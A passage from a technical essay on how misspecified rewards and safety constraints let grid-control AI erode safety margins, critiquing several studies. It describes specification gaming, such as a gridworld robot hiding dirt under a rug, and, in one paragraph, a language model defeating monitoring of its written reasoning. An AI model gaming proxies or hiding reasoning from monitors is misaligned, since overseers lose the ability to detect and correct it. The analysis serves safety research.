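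The weights in Zhou and colleagues' reward are clearly doubtful. The penalty for a new line outage is about 1, while the penalty for lost load is the fraction of the remaining load that customers lose in that step. Cutting off half of all demand therefore adds a penalty of 0.5, less than losing a single line. Zhou and colleagues intended the terms to have similar weights, but they attribute the small improvement in lost load to its small contribution to the reward. The controller mainly improved what contributed most to the reward. It did not make supply worse, so this is a milder failure than the blocked ramp.

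Sami and colleagues appear to give overloads some weight, with a small credit whenever the number of overloaded lines falls and a debit whenever it rises. Over a whole cascade, these sum to the number of overloaded lines at the start minus the number at the end. The cascade stops only when no overloaded lines remain, so the total is the same whatever the controller does. The bonus of 0.5 for stopping is also the same for every strategy, because every simulated cascade eventually stops and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Both terms may speed up learning, but the best strategy depends only on lost load, outages and switching. (As printed, the formula would reward lost load. The description and the results suggest that this is a misprint.)

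Meng and colleagues' reward most resembles J, since it combines cost with the outcome of a cascade. It also gives margin some indirect value, because each trial has up to three shocks and a controller that leaves the lines fully loaded after the first may lose load in the second. However, this encourages margin only against the kinds of shock that occur in training. The simulation also gives every line on a grid the same limit, so it is a poor guide to where real weak points would appear.

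The trained controller may not have added much on the 118-bus grid, where it survived 97.8% of trials and a fixed rule that runs every power station at half its capacity survived 97.0%. If each had 1,000 trials, chance alone could easily produce that gap. On the 14-bus grid, the trained controller had a larger lead over the same rule, 95.5% to 85.6%.

These controllers take over only after something has failed, when saving the grid matters more than cost. The argument about margins concerns ordinary operation, in which a controller has months to trade protection for efficiency. A direct test would train a controller on a score like J in normal conditions and record the margin on every line. It would then simulate failures that were not in the controller's training and compare the damage with that under ordinary dispatch. None of the experiments above does this, and all ran in simulators.

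Operators' own trials of AI are often too limited to provide the evidence either. For example, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from California's grid operator CAISO, describes a prototype assistant that checks maintenance requests and recommends next steps to staff. Its record would provide little evidence of how a controller affects margins when it sets the flows itself.

### More operators with AI

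The RAND result that a simulated grid performed worse as more of its operators had AI comes from a working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). The paper models the grid as a game between generators, which decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which decide how much load to serve on behalf of customers. Performance is total welfare, which is the benefit of consumption minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. The game does not measure line margins.

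At each step, one operator may change its decision. It chooses at random, but with a strong preference for options that pay well:

probability of an option ∝ exp(T × payoff)

A higher T makes operators more likely to choose the best option. Operators with AI can choose any level of output or load, while those without it consider only levels close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues varied the number of operators with AI from one to twelve in each group, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting.

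Welfare rose steadily towards its maximum when there were few AI operators. With more of them it rose faster, but in a growing number of simulations it then fell to a much lower level. An operator that can choose anything will occasionally make a very bad choice by chance, and the next operator may be unable to undo it. For instance, a generator can only partly make up for an aggregator's mistake. Operators without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

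Having more options can also make mistakes more frequent. Suppose an operator is a thousandth as likely to choose each bad option as the best one. The operator then chooses badly about 0.2% of the time with two bad options and about 9% of the time with 100.

Every operator in the model knows the payoff of each option it considers, so the confusion that RAND's popular account blames for the decline is absent. Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that made operators decide faster, lose communications less often or pick the best option more reliably, and none of these advantages caused the decline. When they restricted AI operators to small changes, the sudden falls disappeared, but welfare settled lower than it did with a few unrestricted AI operators.

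These simulations provide little evidence about misspecified rewards, since each operator's payoff rises and falls with total welfare. The AI operators are also just operators with a longer list of options, not trained controllers. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and they warn that the result may be specific to their version. Still, the result suggests that a controller able to make large changes in one step needs a lower error rate than one limited to small changes.

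### Penalties on the visible signs of a problem

If designers notice a controller doing something harmful and penalise only the visible signs of it, the controller may keep doing it. For example, a grid controller penalised for overload alarms could avoid the penalty by moving flow onto lines with no sensors.

Language models carry a similar risk, because developers monitor them partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for the model of that name, the blogger thezvi writes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat this monitoring when it has an incentive to, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. A penalty on what the model writes could create that incentive.

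## When a smaller margin is a good trade

A safety margin can be larger than its benefits justify. In the glucose task of Pan and colleagues, larger networks achieved more safety than the true reward justified, and a grid operator can make the same mistake by keeping a line at half capacity without good reason. A controller that removes such a margin improves the grid, and its score rises. But its score would also rise if the margin had been worth keeping, so we can't tell from the score whether the grid has improved.

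The test has to use the true objective instead of the score. A smaller margin is a good trade if a designer who knew the full consequences would accept it, and a Goodhart failure if it lowers the true objective while the score goes up. Giving up the 20 MW of margin on the town's line is therefore a good trade only if the expected harm to the public that the margin prevents is worth less than the €600 an hour it costs, regardless of how J changes.

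Knowing the full consequences of cutting a margin means knowing every possible outcome, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, but not which one will happen. So neither a blackout the day after the cut nor ten years without one proves whether the cut was a good decision.

The same trade can be good on one grid and bad on another. *Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) used the OPA model to compare one large grid with the same number of nodes split into separate small grids. The large grid had fewer blackouts because it could draw on more power stations by more routes, and its average blackout cut off about the same share of demand. But very large blackouts made up more of the total. The paper assumed that a blackout's cost rises with the square of its size. On that assumption, when an overloaded line had a 7.5% chance of failing, connection reduced risk most at about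 230 nodes and increased it beyond about 500. When the chance was 0.9%, the best size was about 1,900 nodes, although that figure extrapolates beyond the largest grid simulated. A controller scored on the number of blackouts would have rated the largest grid best in both cases.

### Applying the test to three margins

A smaller margin is a good trade when the hazard it guarded against no longer exists, provided the margin wasn't also protecting against something else. Suppose engineers limited the town's line to 80 MW because a damaged joint overheated, then replaced the joint and forgot to change the limit. A controller that goes back to 100 MW saves €600 an hour without exposing anyone to the old danger.

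A controller may run with less margin on a calm day, as long as it can restore the margin before a storm arrives. Faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as frequent in storms as in normal weather, according to Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*. Britain's security standard allows for this difference. It normally permits a loss of up to 1,500 MW of supply if a fault takes out both circuits of a double line, but in bad weather the operator should limit the loss to 300 MW where that costs little.

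**A margin duplicated elsewhere.** Britain is making a trade of this kind with inertia. When a power station trips, inertia slows the fall in frequency until other sources, including batteries paid under a service called Dynamic Containment, can stop it. Before anything responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

50 × lost power / (2 × stored energy) hertz per second

If the grid loses 1 GW while its spinning machines store 120 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s) of energy, the frequency takes about 3.8 seconds to fall from 50 to 49.2 hertz. With 102 GVA.s it takes about 3.3 seconds, so batteries have roughly half a second less to respond. In 2025 NESO, the British system operator, proposed lowering the minimum stored energy from 120 to 102 GVA.s, which would save up to £96 million a year. It also proposed buying another 200 MW of Dynamic Containment.

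Bell, who reviewed the proposal for the regulator, Ofgem, agrees that in principle another store of energy can replace inertia if it is large and fast enough. But a battery helps only if its sensors and software work, whereas a heavy rotor releases energy simply by slowing down. A battery can fully replace inertia only if it works in the same emergencies, and Bell asked for evidence that Dynamic Containment does. The minimum for inertia is also a national total, which NESO tested with a model that gives the whole country a single frequency. On the real grid, the frequency can fall faster in one region than another and trip small generators there. Bell accepts such a model as long as engineers choose its settings cautiously.

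In December 2025, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) withheld approval of the cut, mainly because NESO had not explained its assumptions in enough detail. NESO then submitted a supplementary report arguing that the cut would not materially increase the remaining risk. Ofgem's second letter, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), approved the cut in May. NESO will first go down to 110 GVA.s, and the trial of lower inertia will last at least ten weeks instead of five.

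Ofgem's two letters give different figures for the risk that Britain already runs. In December, Ofgem put the chance of the frequency falling below 49.2 hertz, with minimum inertia at 120 GVA.s, at 1 in 23 years. In May it put the chance at 1 in 7.3 years and wrote that the extra 200 MW would improve it to 1 in 23. In the same letter, it also wrote that the extra 200 MW leaves the risk at 102 GVA.s equal to the old risk at 120, which would mean no improvement. The trade may well be good, but the published figures don't show how good.

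**Some margins protect against hazards nobody has modelled.** Designers can't know the full consequences of shrinking these margins, so they can't apply the test directly. The overvoltage cascade in Spain was such a hazard. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* reports that generators there could switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so some had no margin above the permitted voltage. An estimate based on past European cascades would have put the value of a wider margin at zero.

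The designer can still calculate how large the unmodelled risk would have to be to justify the margin. Keeping 20 MW free on the town's line all year would cost about €5.3 million. At €500 million per cascade, the margin pays for itself if it prevents an unforeseen cascade more often than once in about 95 years. If the break-even rate were once in two years, experience would probably show that the margin was too expensive, while at once in 10,000 years most designers would keep it. At once in 95 years, nobody has the data to decide, so the choice depends on how much the designer trusts the model.

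### The case against N-1

Supporters of aggregate risk measures object that the N-1 criterion guards against single failures regardless of how likely they are or how much the protection costs.

For the city with three lines, N-1 leaves 100 MW of capacity idle in both calm and stormy weather, at a cost of €4,000 an hour. If each line has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault in a calm hour, the protection is worth that cost only when losing the city's imports would cost more than about €133 million. In a storm that makes faults 1,000 times as likely, the threshold falls to about €133,000.

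The storm also makes double failures much more likely. Even if the faults are independent, the chance that two particular lines both fail in the same stormy hour is 1 in 10,000, ten times the chance that one particular line fails in a calm hour. An operator who follows plain N-1 guards against the single failure in calm weather but not the more likely double failure in the storm. Bell calls the risk from events outside the operator's list the residual risk, and notes that operators usually assume it is small without calculating it.

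Operators often satisfy N-1 by planning a correction, such as redispatch, to carry out after a failure. If that correction doesn't work, a single failure can cause a blackout even though the grid meets the criterion. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel, 2016) gives an example in which three power stations serve 100 MW of demand over three lines, each with a limit of 55 MW. The cheapest dispatch that meets N-1 takes 77.5 MW from the cheapest station. If one particular line fails and the redispatch fails too, the other two lines carry 77.5 and 87.5 MW and trip, and customers lose 87.5 MW of supply. In the example, the redispatch has a one in five chance of failing.

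They propose minimising the expected total cost, including the cost of interruptions, subject to a limit on severe losses:

P(loss ≤ s) ≥ 1 − ε

Here s is the largest acceptable loss and ε is a small permitted chance of exceeding it. In the example, s is a third of the worst possible loss and ε is zero. The resulting dispatch costs €2,650 an hour instead of €2,325. No single line failure now cuts anyone off, even if the redispatch fails, and the largest loss falls to 45 MW.

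The expected cost of interruptions doesn't justify spending an extra €325 on the safer dispatch. Karangelos and colleagues report that the safer dispatch lowers this cost from €14.70 to €9.30 an hour, but the lower figure seems to be an arithmetical error. The probabilities and losses they list give an expected cost of about €17, which would be consistent with the safer dispatch relying more on the least reliable power station. The reason to choose the safer dispatch is the limit on severe losses, which depends on ε. The operator must choose the safer dispatch when ε is 1 in 100,000, but the cheaper one is acceptable when ε is 1 in 100.

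*Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) adds a limit on the failure rate to ordinary dispatch and reports that this can significantly reduce the probability of a cascade without vastly increasing generation costs.

### The GARPUR project

GARPUR was a European research project that ran for four years from 2013 and included seven transmission operators. It tried to turn the probabilistic approach into a rule that operators could use. GARPUR's *Final Report Summary* describes four parts:

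- The objective is to minimise total cost to society, including the expected cost of interruptions.
- A reliability target limits the probability of unacceptable outcomes. For example, it might require a 99.9% probability of no severe interruption.
- A discarding principle lets the operator ignore events that together add less than a set amount of risk.
- A relaxation principle applies when no available action meets the target. The operator then ignores more events, starting with the least risky, until some action does.

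Although GARPUR set out to replace N-1, it still added the target as a constraint on minimising total cost. It did so because minimising cost alone could leave the probability of a large interruption too high, or make interruptions more likely in small, vulnerable parts of the network.

Under the discarding principle, the list of events changes with the weather. It may be longer than the N-1 list in a storm and shorter on a calm day, so in calm weather the operator can reduce margins that N-1 would preserve. The relaxation principle is practical for a human operator with no good options, but it would be a weak point in an automatic controller, because a controller that could relax its own threshold might meet the target by leaving out risks.

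In one trial, the French operator RTE simulated four strategies on a corridor in south-eastern France and found that a probabilistic approach should give about the same reliability as today at a lower operating cost. In another, the Icelandic operator Landsnet ran a probabilistic assessment on live data in its control room. The assessment gave useful information alongside the N-1 results and agreed well with operators' experience.

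The largest reported saving came from a planning decision by the Norwegian grid operator Statnett. It compared ways of expanding its grid in the south-west and found that the more secure option cost far more than the interruptions it would prevent. Choosing the less secure option saved about 25%, or €130 million. A separate Norwegian study found that higher transmission limits in one region would greatly reduce market costs without significantly changing the expected cost of interruptions. Both changes were good trades by these estimates, but the estimates rely on modelled failures, and the summary doesn't report any later check against decades of operation.

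Few of the methods had reached everyday practice when the project ended. GARPUR (2017) explains that the methods' accuracy depends on failure data that operators still had to collect, and that regulation was still based on N-1. Karangelos and colleagues note that researchers had proposed probabilistic rules since the 1970s without persuading operators or regulators to adopt them. They mention poor data, heavy computation, and the difficulty of deciding who should pay for security and who should bear the interruptions as obstacles.

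Karangelos and colleagues illustrate that difficulty with two neighbouring regions. The operator of one region caps its own customers' loss at €5,625, assuming that emergency cuts can fall on the other region. But each lost megawatt-hour would harm customers there twice as much. When the researchers choose the cuts that do the least total harm, the first region can lose €11,500, about twice its limit. Its operator had met a probabilistic target only by leaving the neighbouring region's customers out of the calculation.

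### The case for fixed margins

To check N-1, an operator needs a list of components, their limits and a model of the flows, but not failure rates or a price for a blackout, which are the hardest numbers to obtain. Bell doubts that anyone can be confident about the price, because the harm depends on what people use the electricity for, what alternatives they have and how long the outage lasts.

The probabilities of rare events are no easier to establish. By the rule that 11 occurrences are enough to estimate a rare probability within a factor of two, confirming a figure of 1 in 23 years would take about 250 years. It would also take a long time to tell from experience which of the two British figures is right. Ten years without a fall below 49.2 hertz would have a 65% chance of occurring if the true risk were 1 in 23 years, and a 25% chance if it were 1 in 7.3. *Failure Probability Constrained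 AC Optimal Power Flow* presents it as an advantage that operators could choose a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per second. That is one failure in about 32 million years, which is too rare to check against any grid's operating record.

The optimiser's curse makes this weakness worse. With a fixed limit on flow, a controller has no estimated probability to exploit, although the line rating used to set the limit can still be wrong.

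Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. After a blackout in August 2019 cut off more than a million British customers, investigators had to decide whether the operator had followed the security standard. Britain has since begun to explicitly balance cost against risk in frequency control. Bell supports that approach but finds the current rules ambiguous about which events the operator must protect against, so a future inquiry might not reach a firm conclusion. The method also doesn't provide a way to judge what probability is acceptable.

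A fixed margin still depends on probabilities, because somebody once judged that single failures were likely enough to guard against and most combinations were not. It also helps only with hazards that use up the quantity it holds in reserve. In Spain, spare thermal capacity did nothing to hold down the voltage. At Ernestinovo, the N-1 checks didn't include the component that failed.

GARPUR and Karangelos and colleagues both limit severe outcomes as well as considering expected cost, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Their methods look strongest for common failures, such as line faults in bad weather, for which operators can collect plenty of data. For a cascade that may happen once in several decades, the estimated saving from a smaller margin is usually much more certain than the estimated risk, which favours keeping a fixed minimum margin.

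### Hours of shortage and unserved energy

Regulators face a similar choice of measure when they decide how much spare generating capacity a country should have. Engineers call this generation adequacy, meaning whether power stations, storage and imports can together meet demand. Two common measures are

loss-of-load expectation = Σ P(supply < demand)

expected unserved energy = Σ E[max(demand − supply, 0)]

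where each sum runs over the hours of a year. Loss-of-load expectation is the average number of hours a year in which supply falls short. Expected unserved energy is the average amount of energy that customers want but don't get. The table compares three invented systems.

| System | Shortages | Loss-of-load expectation | Expected unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours every year, 100 MW short | 3 hours a year | 300 MWh a year |
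| B | 30 hours in one year out of ten, 2,000 MW short | 3 hours a year | 6,000 MWh a year |
| C | 300 hours in one year out of a hundred, 2,000 MW short | 3 hours a year | 6,000 MWh a year |

All three have the same loss-of-load expectation, although B and C have 20 times as much expected unserved energy as A. B and C have the same expected unserved energy, even though 300 hours of shortage in a single year would probably do more than ten times the harm of 30 hours.

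An optimiser could reduce the number of hours with a shortage while increasing unserved energy. Suppose supply will be 100 MW short in each of two successive hours, and a battery that starts empty loses a fifth of the energy used to charge it. The controller could disconnect another 125 MW of customers in the first hour to charge the battery, then use it to cover the shortage in the second. This would count as an improvement under a loss-of-load standard because the number of hours with a shortage falls from two to one, even though unserved energy rises from 200 to 225 MWh.

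Britain uses the hourly measure. Regulations made in 2014 set its standard at a loss-of-load expectation of three hours a year. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which reviews the system operator's advice on how much capacity to buy, noted that the 2025 target had needed an additional risk premium, and saw this as a further reason for the government to review whether the standard still matches the risk officials accept in practice. Australia's national electricity market uses the energy measure and limits expected unserved energy to 0.002% of demand. If each system in the table served 100 terawatt-hours a year, that limit would be 2,000 MWh, so A would pass and B and C would fail, although all three would meet the British standard.

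### What a shorter tail costs

A design that maximises average performance can have a long tail of large failures, even when the designer has a good estimate of every probability. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show this with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands, more often in some places than others, and burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold trees afterwards.

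Carlson and Doyle planted trees in a model forest one at a time, always where the expected yield would be highest, and reached yields above 0.9. The resulting forest has more firebreaks and smaller patches where sparks are more common. It handles the expected sparks well, but one tree in the wrong cell can let a fire cross a firebreak, and if sparks start to land evenly, large fires become more common than small ones. They call this pattern highly optimised tolerance. They note that the usual engineering remedy is to accept a yield below the peak, much as chemical plants operate below their limits.

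Newman, Girvan and Farmer solved a version of the model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002). In two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to the local spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so patches should be 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. A grid controller that removes margin wherever its model predicts few failures follows similar logic, and an error in its model would matter most in those places.

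Newman and colleagues then made the designer averse to risk. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, the designer's utility is

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

With α = 1, this is the same as maximising yield. Lower values give large fires extra weight. At α = −3, losing half the forest counts about 19 times as much as losing a tenth of it, compared with five times at α = 1. For any negative α, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

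The risk-averse designs had far fewer very large fires and lost little yield. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the mean yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and to 0.888 at α = −5. Newman and colleagues also expect these designs to be more robust to misplaced trees and unexpected sparks, because the largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

They warn that the efficiency loss could be larger in other models, and on a grid it often would be. In the forest model, yield changes smoothly with patch size and is nearly flat around its peak, so a small move away from the best size loses almost no yield. In a linear dispatch, each megawatt of margin costs the same. On the town's line, 20 MW of margin adds 13% to the hourly bill.

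## Ways to protect margins and how they fail

If the public decides that 20 MW of margin on the town's line is worth the €600 an hour it costs, someone has to make the controller keep that margin.

### Penalties on small margins

The designers could charge the controller for any shortfall:

penalty = p × max(0, 20 − m)

Here m is the margin in megawatts and p is the hourly charge for each missing megawatt. Each megawatt of margin the controller gives up saves €30. If p is €29, the controller fills the line, pays €580 in penalties and still gains €20. If p is €31, it keeps exactly 20 MW. Charging only for the shortfall avoids the problem in the earlier dispatch example, where a flat credit of €31 emptied the line because it kept paying for margin beyond what was required.

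*A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the general rule that, for convex problems, a penalty on violations has the same effect as a constraint if its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) states the rule for each constraint separately, so each weight has to exceed only its own constraint's shadow price.

Those prices change. If local power costs €90 instead of €50 on a cold evening, when the grid is under the most stress, a megawatt of margin costs €70 and a charge of €31 no longer protects any of it. A charge of €5,000 would protect the margin on almost any evening without making the controller keep more than 20 MW. But if lost load counts for only €3,000 per megawatt-hour in the score and the local plant fails, the controller will disconnect customers to keep the line at 80 MW.

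Many designers add the safety quantity itself to the score with a fixed weight, as the flat credit did. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that sometimes no weight works. Its example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x within a limit of, say, 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives 90 degrees for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for any c above 1, which is far more cautious than necessary. The criticism does not cover penalties that apply only to violations, like the charge on the shortfall.

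Another of their objections, that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, seems to apply to both kinds of penalty. On the town's line, cutting p from €31 to €29 would remove the entire margin. A change to a stated limit, by contrast, is visible to anyone who reads the specification.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit and letting the training algorithm find the weight. In their example method, the weight rises while the controller violates the limit and falls when it has room to spare. They tested the method on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. It hit the target over a wide range of settings, while none of the fixed weights they tried did. On the grid, such a weight would rise past €70 on the cold evening if it kept adjusting after training and adjusted quickly enough. They acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint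 on its training data and violate it on new data.

### A penalty tested in a gridworld

A small experiment from October 2026 shows what a well-aimed penalty can do. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot to clean a room of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The proxy reward counted the cells that a cheap sensor did not read as dirty. The true reward counted the units of dirt the robot delivered to a bin. The robot could raise the proxy reward without cleaning anything by covering the dirt with a rug.

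Trained on the proxy alone, the robot covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each covered cell and for ending the run with undelivered dirt. Each of these tricks earned the robot only 1 from the sensor, so the penalty outweighed the gain. The robot trained with this penalty covered no cells and delivered two of the four units.

Besides the penalty, the second robot was given demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote those demonstrations and the true reward fell back towards the first robot's, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough.

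Osei also proves that, in this room,

proxy gain = true reward + number of penalised tricks

For the second robot this gives 3 = 2 + 1. It covered nothing, so the remaining trick must have been a unit that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the final policy as free of such behaviour. (The figures have another loose end. Both robots finished with the same sensor score from the same starting layout, yet the paper lists their gains as 2 and 3.)

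The equation implies that a hard cap of K tricks would guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K in every run. Osei used only one layout and did not test the cap. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of tricks. A designer can write that list for a room with one robot and one rug, but a list for a grid would have to include every way of raising J that weakens protection, including those that nobody has noticed.

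### Hard limits

With a hard limit, the designers don't need to decide how heavily to weigh margin against the controller's other goals. If the software forbids more than 80 MW on the town's line, the controller cannot exceed that limit on a cold evening, even if doing so would help it meet its other targets.

But the controller will run the line at exactly 80 MW whenever the town needs that much and remote power is cheaper. The only protection left is then the gap between the enforced limit and the true one, which varies with the weather. On a hot, still day the line sheds heat poorly and might safely carry only 85 MW, which leaves a margin of 5 MW instead of 20.

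Designers therefore have to decide how far inside the true limit to set the enforced one. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) does this for forecast errors much as chemical plants set their back-off, by moving each limit inwards by k standard deviations of the error. The multiplier k depends on how often the operator will accept a violation and on the assumed shape of the error distribution. Suppose forecast errors move the flow on the town's line with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of exceeding 100 MW. If the errors are normally distributed, k is 2.33 and the enforced limit is about 88 MW. If the operator knows only the standard deviation and wants a guarantee that holds for any distribution, k is 9.95 and the limit falls to about 50 MW. The first margin costs about €350 an hour and the second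 about €1,500. The assumed distribution therefore matters more than which of most plausible risk levels the operator accepts, and the controller's daily record provides little evidence about which assumption is right.

A hard limit also protects only the quantity it applies to, so the controller may move the flow to a transformer or busbar coupler that has no such limit.

### Limits on average violations

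Forbidding every violation is expensive, so some rules let a line exceed its limit for a small share of the time. An allowance of 1% is 88 hours a year, and an optimiser will use them at peak demand, when an extra megawatt of flow saves the most money. If the rule also averages over 100 lines, the allowance is 8,760 line-hours a year, enough for one line to be over its limit all year.

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a limit of this kind. In a constrained Markov decision process, the controller maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of some unwanted quantity, such as overloads, below a set limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that this still allows the controller to be unsafe in certain states. Researchers sometimes limit a percentile instead of the mean, but the paper objects that this approach still averages over many runs and so has the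 same problem.

A safety limit can apply at every step instead of on average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods for enforcing such limits. One method is to train the controller with a cap on the largest constraint violation in a run, as in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024). Suppose a controller causes no overload on nine simulated days and a 10 MW overload on the tenth. It meets a 1 MW limit on the average daily peak, but a 1 MW cap on each day's peak would rule it out.

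Grid engineers face the same choice when they allow for forecast errors. They can cap the chance of violating each line or generator limit separately, or cap the chance of violating any limit on the grid. *Corrective Control to Handle Forecast Uncertainty* (2016) took the first approach and allowed each limit a 1% chance of violation. When the dispatch ignored forecast errors, about 85% of the sampled cases violated at least one limit. With the allowances, this fell to about 5%, which is still five times the 1% that a reader might expect from the rule.

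*DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (2019) requires all limits to hold at once with a chosen probability, which makes the problem harder to solve. If the operator applies this constraint in each dispatch interval, the controller can't accept a higher risk of violations at peak demand in exchange for a lower risk at other times. But all the violations could still occur on the same line, and the constraint doesn't limit their size.

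A controller cannot always satisfy limits that apply in every state. After two lines fail in a storm, for example, every available dispatch may overload something. Designers therefore need a rule for which limit to relax first. As with GARPUR's relaxation principle, that rule becomes the weak point if the controller has any influence over when it applies.

### Conditional value at risk

A score could also look directly at the worst outcomes. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. In symbols, for a loss L,

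CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

and the best t is the loss at which the worst cases begin. The table compares three invented operating plans over 100 equally likely years.

| Plan | Losses in 100 years | Chance of a cascade in a year | Mean loss | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MWh in 20 years | 20% | 60 MWh | 300 MWh |
| B | 1,200 MWh in 5 years | 5% | 60 MWh | 1,200 MWh |
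| C | 6,000 MWh in 1 year | 1% | 60 MWh | 1,200 MWh |

A controller scored on cascade probability would choose plan C, while one scored on mean loss would rate the plans equally. CVaR ranks A best but gives B and C the same score, because it takes a plain average of losses over the worst five years. Calculating CVaR at the 1% level would distinguish B from C.

CVaR is a better measure of what the public fears, but the controller still has to estimate it. Suppose plan A also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a 60,000 MWh cascade. Its true CVaR at 5% is then about 1,500 MWh. A 100-year simulation has about a 90% chance of including no such cascade, which gives an estimate of roughly 300 MWh. A single cascade raises the estimate above 12,000 MWh, so a simulation of that length will hardly ever give a figure close to the true one.

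More data reduces the error only slowly when losses have a heavy tail. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove how fast the error can shrink. If the loss raised to the power 1.5 has a finite average but higher powers may not, halving the error can take eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. Blackout sizes with an exponent of −2 would violate even this mild assumption if the size of the grid did not cap the losses. The bound is also proportional to 1/α, so it is five times larger at α = 1% than at α = 5%.

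The choice of plan can be as unstable as the estimate. Mulumudi and colleagues show that under heavy tails a single observation can change which option has the lowest estimated CVaR, even when one option's true CVaR is clearly the lowest. The chance of this falls as data accumulate, but no faster than a power of the sample size. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) cites earlier work in which portfolios chosen by estimated CVaR were fragile even with normally distributed returns. It proposes penalising options whose estimates have a high variance, which on a grid would discourage operating points that few simulations have covered.

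As with estimates of cascade probability, no amount of sampling adds a mechanism that the simulator omits.

### Control barrier functions

Instead of changing the score, designers can filter the controller's actions as it runs. A control barrier function does this for systems that change smoothly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states with a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. For a line, h could be the thermal margin. In its simplest form, the condition is

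ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to the margin that is left.

If α is 0.1 per minute, a line with 20 MW of margin may lose at most 2 MW of it per minute, and once the margin is down to 5 MW, at most 0.5 MW per minute. When the controller's chosen action would shrink the margin faster than this, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action. If noise or a modelling error pushes the line over its limit, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise.

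The condition still allows the margin to erode. A controller that always uses the full allowance has 7.4 MW of its 20 MW left after ten minutes and 1 MW after half an hour. The filter is working as designed, because the controller never crosses the limit. To keep 20 MW free, the designers have to define h as 80 MW minus the flow, so they must again decide where to put a hard limit. Ames and colleagues mention older conditions under which h could never fall, and reject them as too strict. Such conditions would be unworkable on a grid, where demand rises every morning.

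The guarantee also depends on a good model and equipment that can respond. If a neighbouring line trips and 30 MW arrives at once, a rule about rates of change can't help. The function h would have to measure the margin left after such a failure, as the N-1 criterion does.

### A shielded grid controller

Switching a line on or off is a sudden change, so grid controllers need a cruder filter called a shield, which simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the result would be unsafe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) combines a shield with a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, each of which disconnects a single line or does nothing. The shield simulates one step ahead and replaces an action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

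Malik trained the controller on a 14-bus grid, then tested it on the same grid with a forced line outage. Malik also tested it, without retraining, on a larger grid described as having 118 buses. Each run lasted up to 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest loading of any line in a run, averaged over the runs.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, forced outage | Plain | 50 | 121% |
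| | Plain with shield | 158 | 114% |
| | Two-level with shield | 200 | 85% |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain | 200 | 88% |
| | Shield only | 200 | 91% |
| | Two-level without shield | 200 | 98% |
| | Two-level with shield | 200 | 87% |

On the small grid, the full system did far better than the plain controller. Its smallest margin during a run averaged 15%, and the shield intervened only once every four runs. Since the shield enforces a margin of only 2%, most of the rest must have come from the actions the controller chose.

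The shield was meant to keep every line below its limit, but the plain controller with a shield still reached an average peak of 114%. Blocking an action doesn't help when doing nothing also leaves a line overloaded, which can happen after an outage.

The transfer result only weakly supports the full system. All four controllers survived every step on the larger grid, and the full system's margin of 13% was one percentage point better than the plain controller's. The shield alone left less margin than no shield. The grid may also have been smaller than described, because Malik lists 59 lines and a connected 118-bus grid needs at least 117.

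Malik defines the safety margin as one minus the highest loading and promises both average and worst-case figures, but the tables contain only averages. Readers of a study on safety margins would most want the worst case, which an average doesn't show. An average peak of 85% over 20 runs could mean that every run peaked at 85%, or that one run reached 98% and the other 19 about 84%.

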